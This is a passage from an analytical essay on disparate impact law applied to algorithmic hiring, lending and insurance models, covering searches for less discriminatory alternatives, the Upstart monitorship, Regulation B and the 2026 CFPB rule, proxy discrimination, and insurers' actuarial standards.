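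The table shows how the chosen model differed from the average of the models drawn. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and utility is the kind of score described above.

| Dataset and model | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the choice really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7* | −0.019* | 64% |
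| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0* | +0.012* | 37% |
| Adult, random forest, new random numbers | −0.6* | +0.013* | 30% |
| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 | −0.006 to +0.003 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

On Adult, every search reduced the gap, and both random forest searches also improved utility. Most of the reductions were small, but the methods were crude. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, the search had no measurable benefit. The model it chose had the smallest gap on new records about 1% of the time, the same as picking one of 100 models at random.

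The last column also counts against the "considered and rejected" rule. Even on the Adult dataset, in 27% to 70% of trials an honest search passed over a model that turned out to be less discriminatory. A firm that kept good records of its search would give challengers a list of rejected models, some of which would look better in hindsight.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart is an online lender whose model uses machine learning and unusual data, including borrowers' education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed in December 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Black and colleagues present the case as a successful search for less discriminatory alternatives. Two of them had advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a party to the agreement, though they used only the public reports.

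The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It then trained models on every subset of the original features and tried different training settings. It compared them using Upstart's performance score, which reflects both the risk that borrowers default and the risk that they repay early and so pay less interest.

Upstart calculated that score five times on different parts of its data and took the average. Because the five results varied, the monitor put two uncertainty bands around the average, one of 10 points either way for 68% confidence and one of 20 points either way for 95%. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty in its own model, so an alternative that scored inside a band was likely to serve the business similarly well.

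One alternative significantly reduced the approval gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and scored within the 10-point band. Another reduced the gaps more but scored only within the 20-point band.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused this one, saying the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". It proposed its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement.

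The monitor's bands are generous enough that an alternative can fall inside them and still be reliably worse. Two models tested on the same records tend to do well or badly together, so the difference between them can be clearer than either score. For the commuting employer, the wider band would be about 17 workers either side of 400, so shift questions that kept only 383 people would count as equal. At $5,000 a resignation, those 17 extra resignations would cost the employer $85,000.

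A firm that insists on almost exactly matching its current model's score will rarely adopt an alternative. The monitor warned that testing would then risk becoming "window-dressing". It would be better to measure the difference in performance between the two models directly, estimate what it would cost the firm in money, and decide whether the smaller disparity is worth that cost.

The search also took almost two years, and Upstart replaced the model before the monitor finished. Because the alternatives improved on a model no longer in use, the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the method to its newer models. Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy for a protected group, yet Black applicants faced lower approval rates. A check for proxies alone would have missed this disparity, which a search for alternatives could probably have reduced.

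### Judging an alternative after the fact

Challengers who do get the firm's records can make an alternative look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example. If no two applicants are identical, someone could write a rule that selects exactly the people who succeeded in the firm's old records and an equal share of each group among later applicants. The rule would appear perfectly accurate and free of disparity, but it would be useless for judging anyone who applied after that, because it only reproduces recorded outcomes.

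Testing on held-back records would reveal a model that fits only the records used to choose it, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have seen all the records. Later records don't solve the problem either, because they show outcomes only for the people the firm selected.

The three authors therefore propose a standard of reasonableness. An alternative counts if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the firm's model on future cases, with a significantly smaller disparity. The court should be wary if the firm uses a simple formula and the challengers offer an elaborate neural network, because complex models fit old records more easily. Two models of the same kind are easier to compare.

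The shift questions do well on this standard, since they are about as simple as the distance rule and are obviously connected to the job. But if the form had contained 200 questions, one of them might have matched the distance rule by chance. A court would need to know how many questions the challengers had tried.

The date of the evidence matters too. Suppose two models look identical during development, the firm picks one, and later records show that the other would have excluded fewer people from group B. It seems unfair to blame the firm for its past decisions, because it could not have known, but sensible to make it switch models. Laufer and colleagues leave courts to decide which of these purposes the third step serves.

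### Searching without the firm's model

Challengers who cannot get the firm's model would have to train their own model of similar size, which few could afford. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that challengers prove a better model exists instead of building one.

Cen and her co-authors plot each model on a chart, with its forecasting error on one axis and its gap between groups on the other. A curve shows the lowest error achievable at each size of gap. If the firm's model lies well away from the curve, it could be improved, and the distance suggests how easily the firm could have found a better one. Drawing the curve for a large model would normally mean training many large models. They derived a formula for the curve's shape, so a challenger can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and extrapolate.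 The firm would have to provide test data, a small sample of its training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data it learned from.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data. It also assumes that applicants' features are unrelated to their group, which is false for the employer in the commuting example, because group B lives farther out. They admit that the assumption does not hold in general but argue that this should not matter for the best models.

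Courts may also resist. They have rejected speculative alternatives, and a curve shows that a better model probably exists but doesn't identify it. The paper leaves open how judges would react, but suggests that the curve could at least support a request for more access to the firm's data.

None of these methods can find an alternative that depends on information nobody collected. If the employer's form had never asked about shifts, someone searching its records could have tried every model based on distance and still missed the better question. The applicants would have had to think of that question themselves and find evidence that it worked.

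## How the test has been applied to credit scoring

Congress never wrote the three-step test into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The act, passed in 1974, barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress extended the ban to other grounds, including race, colour, religion, national origin and age. A Senate report that year said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, with *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides, especially on burdens of proof. In January 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules under the act, relied on this history to adopt what it called the "effects test" in a footnote to its Regulation B.

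The Board's staff later explained the test in a commentary, in terms close to the three steps used in employment. In their example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men. A lender could probably keep the minimum if it could show that income was related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this act allows disparate impact claims. A mortgage applicant could therefore rely on two federal statutes, but an applicant for a credit card or a car loan had only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

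### What makes a scoring system sound

A traditional credit score awards points for facts such as missed payments, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. Regulation B has a category for "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring systems. A system must meet four conditions to qualify:

1. Its developer compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who had applied within a reasonable preceding period.
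2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts and operating costs.
3. Its developer built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

The main benefit of qualifying is that the lender may score age directly, as long as it does not count being 62 or older against an applicant. It may not score any other protected characteristic. According to the commentary, even if a system qualified, applicants could still challenge its neutral factors under the effects test.

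These conditions resemble criterion validity in employment, with default as the outcome. Default is harder for a prejudiced manager to distort than a supervisor's rating, but a lender's own pricing can still bias it. If a lender charges one group higher interest, more people in that group will default.

To justify using a variable, a lender mainly had to show that it was statistically linked to default. In its 1997 guidance, the federal bank regulator also looked for an understandable relationship to the applicant's creditworthiness. Missed payments pass both tests easily. Years at the same address may predict default just as reliably, but the reason is less clear, because long residence might be a proxy for age or home ownership.

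Lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can ask for these. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. Under the commentary, one accepted way to choose them is to compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 160:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
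|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 80 | 75 | None |
| Card balances | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Years at address | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 115 | 160 | 45 |

The lender's notice would list card balances and years at address, but it would not have to explain why either factor predicts default. Under the commentary, a lender must disclose a reason such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant cannot see its connection to default. A notice therefore helps a challenger identify a variable but doesn't show whether its use is justified.

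This method depends on each factor having its own points. A machine-learning model might count a short time at an address heavily against a renter with two loans and not at all against a homeowner, so "years at address" has no single shortfall to report.

### Why checking variables one by one can fail

Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, objected more broadly to this kind of review in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She argued that lenders and regulators cannot rule out the use of race by inspecting a model's inputs, because information about race is spread across many variables that look harmless on their own.

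Some arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose half of all applicants come from group A and half from group B. A lender holds a series of yes-or-no facts about them, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and within each group the facts are unrelated to one another. Someone guesses that an applicant belongs to group A if most of the facts are true:

| Facts used | Groups guessed correctly |
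|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

If each fact has a correlation of only 0.2 with group membership, a reviewer would probably not call any one of them a close proxy. However, 101 such facts together identify the group almost perfectly if they do not overlap. Real facts do overlap, so a lender would need more of them, but a machine-learning model may have thousands.

Gillis simulated algorithmic loan pricing on detailed mortgage records to test three common remedies: excluding protected characteristics, excluding their proxies as well, and restricting the model to approved variables. She found that none achieved its own aim or accounted for the benefits of accurate prediction. The dispute over Upstart's model, in which a search for close proxies found none, is consistent with her findings.

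She also found that including a protected characteristic can reduce disparities, and the commuting rule suggests why. In one of the mixed cases, distance predicted resignations in group A but not in group B. A model without group membership as an input applies group A's pattern to everyone, so it penalises distant applicants from group B. Adding group membership would remove that penalty.

Gillis would have regulators examine outcomes instead, by running the lender's model on a set of applicants and checking whether similar borrowers from different groups receive similar terms. Regulators would not need to inspect the model's internals, but someone would have to decide which borrowers count as similar, and that decision would reopen much of the old argument about which variables are legitimate.

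In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020), Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Nancy Wallace and Richard Stanton defend reviewing inputs. Under their "Input Accountability Test", a lender first names the legitimate quality it wants to measure, such as the ability to repay. It then removes from each input the variation that quality explains, and rejects the input if the remainder is correlated with a protected group. Height in *Dothard* would fail as a measure of strength, because a woman is usually shorter than a man of the same strength.

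This test is stricter than checking whether a feature predicts within each group. In case two of the commuting example, distance predicted equally well in both groups, but it would still fail because group B's reliable workers lived farther out than group A's. Most variables in a large lender's records would also fail, since few are distributed identically among the creditworthy members of every group. The principle is clear, but a lender with thousands of inputs would need to tolerate some small differences, and Gillis was concerned about the presence of many small differences.

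Her later work moved towards measuring a model's accuracy for each group. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that underwriting has become too complex for anyone to check the causal role of each input, and that regulators have focused too narrowly on approval rates and loan terms. It recommends that regulators also consider differential validity, which exists when a criterion such as a credit score predicts repayment better for one group than for another. Credit reports contain less data on racial minorities, partly because their families had less access to credit.

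A lender could satisfy a test of approval rates and still treat one group badly. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants in each group would repay, and the lender approves 50 from each group. In group A it chooses well, and 45 of the 50 repay. In group B it chooses at random, and 35 repay. The impact ratio is 1.0, but 30% of the approved borrowers in group B default, compared with 10% in group A, and 35 of group B's creditworthy applicants are refused a loan, compared with 25 of group A's. Caro and colleagues simulated a lender and found that better data may make forecasts for group B more accurate while widening the gap in approvals. They would let regulators decide how much weight to give accuracy and equal approval rates.

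### The 2026 credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, has removed the effects test from it. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The regulation now provides that ECOA does not authorise disparate impact liability. It still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour a group. On the bureau's reading, a lender whose model reconstructs race from 101 harmless facts does not violate ECOA unless someone intended the model to do so.

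The CFPB gave these reasons:

- ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no words about effects. Title VII has such words ("otherwise adversely affect"), and so does the Fair Housing Act ("otherwise make unavailable").
- The Board relied only on committee reports in 1977 and never examined the text of the statute.
- Liability for effects might push lenders to consider race when they set their policies, or deter them from trying new methods. The bureau also had constitutional doubts.

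Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argued against it in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The group pointed out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* and that Congress modelled the credit law on that case. It also thought regulators and judges were unlikely to have misread the statute for 50 years.

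The argument from the phrase is weak. The provision in *Griggs* used "because of", and, as the CFPB noted, the Court treated the two phrases as interchangeable. Some commenters pointed instead to a clause that makes a lender's intent relevant to punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But the clause also covers failures to send proper notices, and those could be the unintentional violations, so it doesn't show much about disparate impact.

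The critics have a better argument in *Inclusive Communities*. The Supreme Court held there that disparate impact claims were also available under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which forbids lenders "to discriminate" because of race and does not mention effects. The CFPB answered that the Court barely explained this holding and relied on a 1979 case about a statute in which a neighbouring clause did mention effects, whereas no clause in ECOA does. That difference is real, but Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA in the same year that the Senate report named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides, which makes the history harder to dismiss than the bureau suggests.

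Judges will have to decide whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows disparate impact claims, because they stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. According to commenters on the rule, the Ninth Circuit has allowed such claims, and the Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed that they exist without deciding. Rejected applicants can still sue for disparate impact, but they must first persuade a judge that the bureau is wrong to say the act doesn't cover it.

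The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the rule. It argues that the bureau ignored important comments, miscounted costs and benefits, and had no validly appointed head. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston (*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer, 2026).

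Federal enforcement had already stopped. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking only for intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Lenders must still give reasons for a rejection, so applicants can learn that a variable counted against them, but these agencies won't ask the lender to justify the variable's effect on their group.

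### Housing loans

In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing the disparate impact rule it had restored in 2023. HUD (2026) argued that courts should interpret the Fair Housing Act, since they owe no deference to the department's reading, and that an executive order had told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability where they could. In August HUD proposed similar changes to its rules for organisations that receive federal housing money, and took comments until 9 October. HUD does not appear to have finalised either proposal by early December 2026.

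HUD maintains that removing the rule would not affect anyone's rights, but removal would let each court choose its own order of proof and its own wording of the third step, both of which the rule now fixes. A lender might then win in one region with a model that it would have to replace in another. The right to sue would remain, because it rests on the statute and on *Inclusive Communities*.

Fair Housing Act claims remain available for mortgages, home equity loans and loans to repair a home. The CFPB's change matters most for other credit, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists as credit cards, personal loans, most car finance and some small-business credit. For these loans, a lender may also have only a score to rely on, with no house as security.

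### State law and AI underwriting

For those loans, applicants now depend largely on state law. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted one of the most detailed rules, which covers employment, housing and home lending. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association says state officials apply the rule to credit history, minimum incomes and automated tools. The association also says that challengers may rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that a housing lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. If so, New Jersey makes lenders carry the burden that federal law places on challengers, and goes further than the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose. The association argues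 that federal law overrides the rule and that the rule pushes lenders to consider race.

Massachusetts applied its law to an AI model in July 2025, when its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the default rate of the applicant's college, which she said led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. She also objected to an automatic rejection based on immigration status and to inaccurate reasons in rejection notices. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and document how it governs them.

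Because the case settled, no court decided whether the college default rate was justified. The rate very probably predicts default, and a lender could give an understandable reason for this, such as graduates' earnings. But it describes other people who attended the applicant's college, much as Ruth is judged by her neighbours under the 10-mile rule. If colleges with many Black students have high default rates because their graduates have less family wealth to fall back on, the rate would partly be a proxy for race. Earnest could have checked whether the rate still predicted default among applicants of the same race, and whether earnings or existing debts would have predicted default equally well.

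## Why insurers have needed only a correlation with losses

Car insurers in most US states charge people with poor credit records more, although nobody has established why those people cost more to insure. Insurers can do this because they work to a standard called actuarial justification, under which a difference in price is fair if it matches a difference in expected losses. Expected losses are the average amount an insurer will pay out on customers of a given type.

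The standard comes from state law. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, drafts model laws for states to copy. NAIC (2021) quotes two that forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, meaning price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Under Pennsylvania's more lenient version, quoted in Society of Actuaries (2016), a rate is unfair only if it "clearly fails to reflect with reasonable accuracy" those differences.

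In these laws, discrimination means treating customers differently for any reason, not just because of race or sex. The standard does restrain insurers, because they must charge two people with the same risk the same premium. United Policyholders' *Price Optimization* describes a Pennsylvania notice against using software to set prices that don't track costs, for example by charging more to customers who are unlikely to shop around.

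Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, follow professional rules built on the same idea. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), an actuary can justify using a characteristic by showing that it correlates with costs, without showing that it causes them. The board's proposed revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2024), would also require a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but actuaries would still not have to prove a cause.

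### A fair price with no cause behind it

Suppose the 800 people in the commuting example all insure their cars with one company. They take the train to work, so living far from the site doesn't make them drive more. Group B earns less and buys older cars, so only a quarter of its cars have automatic emergency brakes, compared with three quarters of group A's. Each year, 6% of cars with these brakes and 14% of cars without them have a claim, and each claim costs $5,000. So 8% of group A and 12% of group B have a claim, wherever they live.

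The insurer records neither brakes nor group membership, but it does know how far each customer lives from work:

| | Group A drivers | Group B drivers | Claims | Expected loss per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 miles | 300 | 200 | 24 + 24 = 48 | $480 |
| Farther away | 100 | 200 | 8 + 24 = 32 | $533 |

If the insurer charges distant drivers $53 more, the surcharge equals the difference in losses and premiums cover claims, so the surcharge is actuarially justified. But within each group, distant drivers are no more likely to have a claim than nearby ones. The covariance within the groups is therefore zero, and distance is only a proxy for group membership.

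Regulators have sometimes refused to accept loss data as sufficient. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner rejected an insurer's car insurance rates based on sex, although the insurer had derived them from its losses (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 1982). He relied partly on the state constitution's guarantee of equal rights for men and women, and the courts upheld his decision. But insurers in most states may still use sex directly to set car insurance rates, while employers can almost never use it directly in hiring.

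### How the standard differs from business necessity

| Step | Business necessity | Actuarial justification |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | Challengers show that the practice falls more heavily on a protected group | Nobody has to compare protected groups |
| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job related and necessary | The price difference must match expected losses and expenses |
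| Alternatives | Challengers can win with a less discriminatory practice that the employer refuses | The insurer can keep an accurate variable even if another would cause a smaller disparity |

The 2005 actuarial standard lists other characteristics "that would produce equivalent results" among the practical considerations, along with cost and effort, but it doesn't tell actuaries to prefer the one with the smaller disparity.

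Insurers can arguably be treated differently, because forecast losses make up most of the cost of the protection they sell, whereas an employer's forecast of who will quit is only one means of getting the work it wants. An insurer's mistakes also do less damage to each person, since a distant driver loses $53 while Ruth lost a job because of her address. This argument is weaker when an insurer uses a forecast to refuse cover, or when the surcharge is large enough to price someone out of driving.

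### What the FTC found about credit scores

Insurers began using credit-based insurance scores in the mid-1990s. Like ordinary credit scores, they summarise late payments, debts and the length of a person's credit history, but they predict insurance claims instead of missed payments. In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out whether the scores were a proxy for race and whether a less discriminatory version was possible.

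The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001, supplied by five insurers with 27% of the car insurance market. The FTC added race and ethnicity from Social Security records and the typical income of each customer's neighbourhood. It then ranked customers by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared the groups' claims while holding other risk factors such as age and driving history constant.

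Customers with low scores made more claims, though the claims were mostly no larger. Only about 12 in 100 cars in the lowest-scoring tenth had a collision claim in a year, compared with about 5 in 100 in the highest. Among African Americans, 26% were in the lowest-scoring tenth and 3% were in the highest. The commission estimated that using scores raised the predicted cost of insuring African Americans by 10% and Hispanics by 4.2%, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians.

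To look for a proxy effect, the FTC estimated the relationship between scores and claims again, this time holding race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income constant. The table shows how many times more the lowest-scoring tenth of customers cost than the highest:

| Type of cover | Without those controls | With those controls |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
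| Collision damage to the customer's car | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft, fire and other damage to the car | 1.95 | 1.74 |

Scores predicted claims within every racial and ethnic group, so they were not just a proxy for race, ethnicity or income. With weights corrected for the proxy effect, scores raised the predicted cost by 8.9% for African Americans instead of 10%, and by 3.5% for Hispanics instead of 4.2%. The proxy effect therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. Other ordinary variables, such as how long a customer had been with the company, had proportionally similar proxy effects. The proxy effect of scores was largest for theft and fire cover, but the FTC warned that its data on local risk were poor for this cover.

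The rest of the increase is still a disparate impact. Under the three-step test, an insurer would have to justify it without an established cause. The FTC considered several explanations. Careful people may be careful with both money and cars. People short of money may drive more, neglect repairs, or claim for small dents that others would pay to repair themselves.

It could test only the last of these. If neglected repairs were the reason, scores should matter much less for new cars. Among the oldest cars, the lowest-scoring tenth cost 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth. Among the newest, the ratio was 1.68, so repairs could explain only a little of the pattern. A judge who looked for prediction within each group would accept these scores, but one who followed Grimmelmann and Westreich in demanding an explanation might not.

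### The FTC's search for an alternative

The FTC also built its own scores from 180 credit variables. Its baseline model used the 15 that best predicted claims. It then tried three ways of reducing the gaps between groups:

1. It held race, ethnicity and income constant while choosing the variables. Only two of the 15 changed.
2. It built a model using only non-Hispanic white customers, so that no variable could gain weight by detecting race. Eight variables changed, but most were of the same kinds, such as late payments and high debts.
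3. It penalised variables that predicted race or ethnicity well. This removed every variable that dealt directly with late payments.

The first two models predicted claims about as well as the baseline but left the gaps between groups almost unchanged, because the proxy effect was small and removing it left most of the disparity in place. The third model cut the share of African Americans in the lowest-scoring tenth from 27% to 14% but predicted claims much less well. The commission concluded that no suitable alternative was readily available, but accepted that someone might still build one.

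That search was narrow by current standards. Upstart's monitor, for example, tried a range of feature subsets and training settings. The FTC also did not look outside credit reports, where a variable such as miles driven might have replaced part of the score.

Four of the five commissioners approved the report. The fifth, Pamela Jones Harbour, distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to insideARM. The same insurers had supplied the policy data for an earlier study commissioned by their trade associations. A lawyer quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007) complained that the commission had played down its own findings on race.

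The study also measured income only by neighbourhood, so scores could still have been a proxy for each customer's own income. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) report in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a later study by Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2017) looked for that effect at one insurer and found none. This result agrees with the FTC's, but a study of one insurer's customers doesn't show whether the same is true across the market.

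### Proxy discrimination by AI

Law professors Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which the practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. The firm need not intend this or know about it.

They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is probably why membership predicts claims. If the model already included each person's genetic risk, membership would probably add nothing to its predictions. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even though the surcharge falls mostly on African Americans, because membership would still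 predict claims among people of the same race.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI makes this kind of discrimination "virtually inevitable" under certain conditions:

1. The law forbids a firm to use a trait, such as sex or a genetic condition.
2. The trait helps to predict the outcome, and no permitted data capture that information more directly.
3. The AI searches many variables for anything correlated with the outcome.
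4. The AI therefore finds variables correlated with the trait. If the firm removes the obvious ones, it finds less obvious ones.

*Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) describes a car insurer that is not allowed to consider sex but finds that shopping at a men's clothing store predicts claims.

The argument shows that there will be some proxy effect, but not how large. The FTC's scores could easily have acted as a proxy for race, since insurers paid out 48% more on injury cover for African Americans than for comparable white customers, yet the proxy effect was modest. An AI that uses shopping and social media data as well as credit reports has far more ways to infer a trait, so the 2007 figures are probably a poor guide to the size of its proxy effect.

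Prince and Schwarcz consider ordinary disparate impact liability an ineffective remedy. They suggest that lawmakers could instead:

- allow only approved variables;
- require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups;
- require a plausible causal link between each variable and the outcome;
- require models that remove proxy effects.

A developer can remove them by including the forbidden trait during training, so that other variables don't absorb its effect, and then giving everyone the same value for it when setting prices. In the car insurance example, a model trained on both group membership and distance would learn that distance doesn't help predict losses. With the group effect averaged out, all 800 drivers would pay $500.

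### The insurers' case for accurate prices

*Matching Rate to Risk*, published by NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, argues that a price is unfair only if it doesn't match the customer's risk. Insurers argue that removing a variable that accurately predicts losses makes safer customers pay for riskier ones. The FTC's figures support this. Using scores would lower the predicted cost for 59% of customers and raise it for 41%, and banning scores would reverse those changes.

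Insurers also fear adverse selection, in which customers who know they are being overcharged leave. Suppose the insurer in the example charges all 800 drivers $500, and a rival starts asking about brakes. The rival can charge the 400 drivers with automatic brakes $300 each, which is what they cost to insure. The first insurer keeps the other 400, who cost $700 each, and loses $80,000 a year if it still charges $500.

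An insurer that ignores an accurate variable its rivals use risks losing its safer customers to them, but a ban covers the rivals too. Safer drivers could then avoid the higher price only by buying less cover or none, and nearly every state requires drivers to carry some insurance. The argument for allowing accurate variables is stronger for life insurance, which people can choose not to buy. According to the 2005 actuarial standard, some nineteenth-century life insurance societies failed after ignoring differences in risk.

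The FTC found little sign of such damage in car insurance. From 1996 to 2003, the share of drivers in state programmes for people no private insurer will cover changed in nearly the same way whether or not the state allowed credit scores. The commission did warn that insurers forbidden to use a variable might avoid the customers it identifies, for example by not opening offices in risky areas. It doubted this would happen much with credit scores, because an insurer sees a person's score only after that person applies.

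Actuaries have also argued that disparate impact law contradicts the rate laws. Miller (2009) reasons that every variable could have a disparate impact because no group is spread evenly across all risk categories, and that removing accurate variables would make rates unfairly discriminatory. But an insurer could still justify a variable at the second step, and accurate loss forecasts would be its best evidence. The two standards conflict only if a court rejects an accurate variable because its benefit is too small or an alternative exists.

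### The lawsuits over the housing rule

The Fair Housing Act covers homeowners' insurance, so HUD's 2013 rule subjected insurers to the three-step test. Two trade associations sued that year, and one of them, NAMIC, later continued alone. The insurers relied mainly on the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally stops federal laws that don't deal specifically with insurance from overriding state insurance law.

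In 2014, Judge Richard Leon struck down the rule on the broader ground that the act covered only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that reading the next year in *Inclusive Communities*. The case went back to Leon, who ruled for HUD in 2023, more than ten years after the case began, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023). He found that applying the rule to insurers' prices and decisions about whom to cover did not conflict with the act.

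HUD had meanwhile tried to give the insurers much of what they wanted. Its 2019 proposal disclaimed any intention to override state insurance law. It would also have given firms two ways to defend a predictive model. A firm could have shown that the model predicted risk and that its inputs were not close proxies for protected characteristics, which is little more than an insurer must show under state law. Or it could have shown that a recognised outside body had produced the model and set the industry standard, without having to explain the model.

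NAMIC appealed the 2023 ruling. Eighteen Democratic attorneys general supported HUD and denied that state law shielded insurers, according to State AG Report. At the hearing in November 2024, one judge called the association's argument "bogus", according to Law360's *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD, et al*. But HUD asked for a pause in January 2025, after the change of administration. In October 2025 it told the court it intended to reconsider the rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From ‘Disparate Impact’ Liability*. A proposal to remove the rule followed in January 2026. It would give the insurers most of what they sued for, though not immunity from the act itself.

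### Colorado and New York

Two states have moved towards testing insurers' models for unequal effects. A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores, social media habits and shopping records, and of algorithms that rely on them. This use is unfair discrimination under the law if the data are correlated with a protected characteristic and the result is disproportionately bad for people with that characteristic, beyond what a "reasonable correlation" with losses and costs can support. An insurer can still defend itself with a correlation, but the effect on the protected group now matters too.

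Colorado's regulators started with life insurers, which since 2023 have had to document their data and models and set up procedures for finding unfair discrimination. In 2025 the regulators extended these duties to car and health insurers. A 2023 draft on testing would have made life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses and investigate if a group's approval rate was significantly lower, by at least five percentage points. That threshold can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule, because a significant difference between approval rates of 90% and 85% would trigger an investigation even though their ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths.

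New York's insurance regulator came closer to the employment test in a July 2024 circular on using outside data and AI to set prices and decide whom to cover. Under the circular, insurers should check whether their systems affect a protected group disproportionately. If so, they need a legitimate and fair explanation for the difference, and must then look for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet their needs. Because insurers do all this themselves, the circular resembles the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose for employers and lenders. It is guidance on existing law and creates no new right for customers to sue.

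The insurer in the example would have trouble explaining its distance surcharge, because distance is unrelated to claims within either group. If it asked about brakes instead, it could easily explain its premiums, which would be $300 or $700. Group A's average premium would then fall from $493 to $400 and group B's would rise from $507 to $600, widening the gap from about $13 to $200. Unless the insurer found a better predictor, it could narrow that gap only by charging drivers with safer cars more than they cost to insure.

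## The objection that the test pushes firms to decide by race

An insurer that overcharged drivers with safer cars in order to narrow the gap between two groups' premiums would be setting prices by their racial results. Critics of disparate impact law think it pushes every firm in that direction. They argue as follows:

1. Almost every selection criterion favours some group over another.
2. Any large difference lets challengers sue, and the employer must then pay experts to meet a standard that judges read in different ways.
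3. The cheapest protection is to look at each group's results beforehand and choose criteria that make them roughly even.
4. An applicant who loses a job because the employer wanted a different racial mix has lost it because of race.
5. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government may not pressure employers into doing so.

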